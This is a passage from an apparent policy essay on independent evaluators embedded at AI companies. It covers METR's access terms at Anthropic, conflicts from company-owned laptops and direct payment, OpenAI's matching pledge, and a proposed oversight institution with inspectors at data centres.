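According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have desks, work laptops and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them freely. The company has given up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, but METR may say what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. SecureBio has less access and needs permission to publish.

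These terms give METR more than the six days' access that its investigators had at OpenAI. But the laptops belong to Anthropic, and the CIA's treatment of the Senate's investigators shows the risk of using equipment supplied by the institution under investigation. Researchers who used Anthropic's own AI to analyse its records would also depend on the company under review for their analysis.

Payment is another weakness. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest under rules that included payment from a central fund. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other large commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled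 the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing trials in which nonprofits would use their own money.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI chose four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice on his blog, thezvi, but argues that the terms of the assessors' agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which several AI companies made a weaker commitment to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

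An evaluator with a desk at the company can notice things that no network tap would record, such as an engineer who is worried about a test. But a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. The founders of the invented institution could give the overseers a permanent right to stay, pay them from a separate fund, and let them bring their own computers and rival analysts. Six people would be enough for one data centre's offices but not for 40 sites, so the institution would still need the inspectors and cameras at the hangars.
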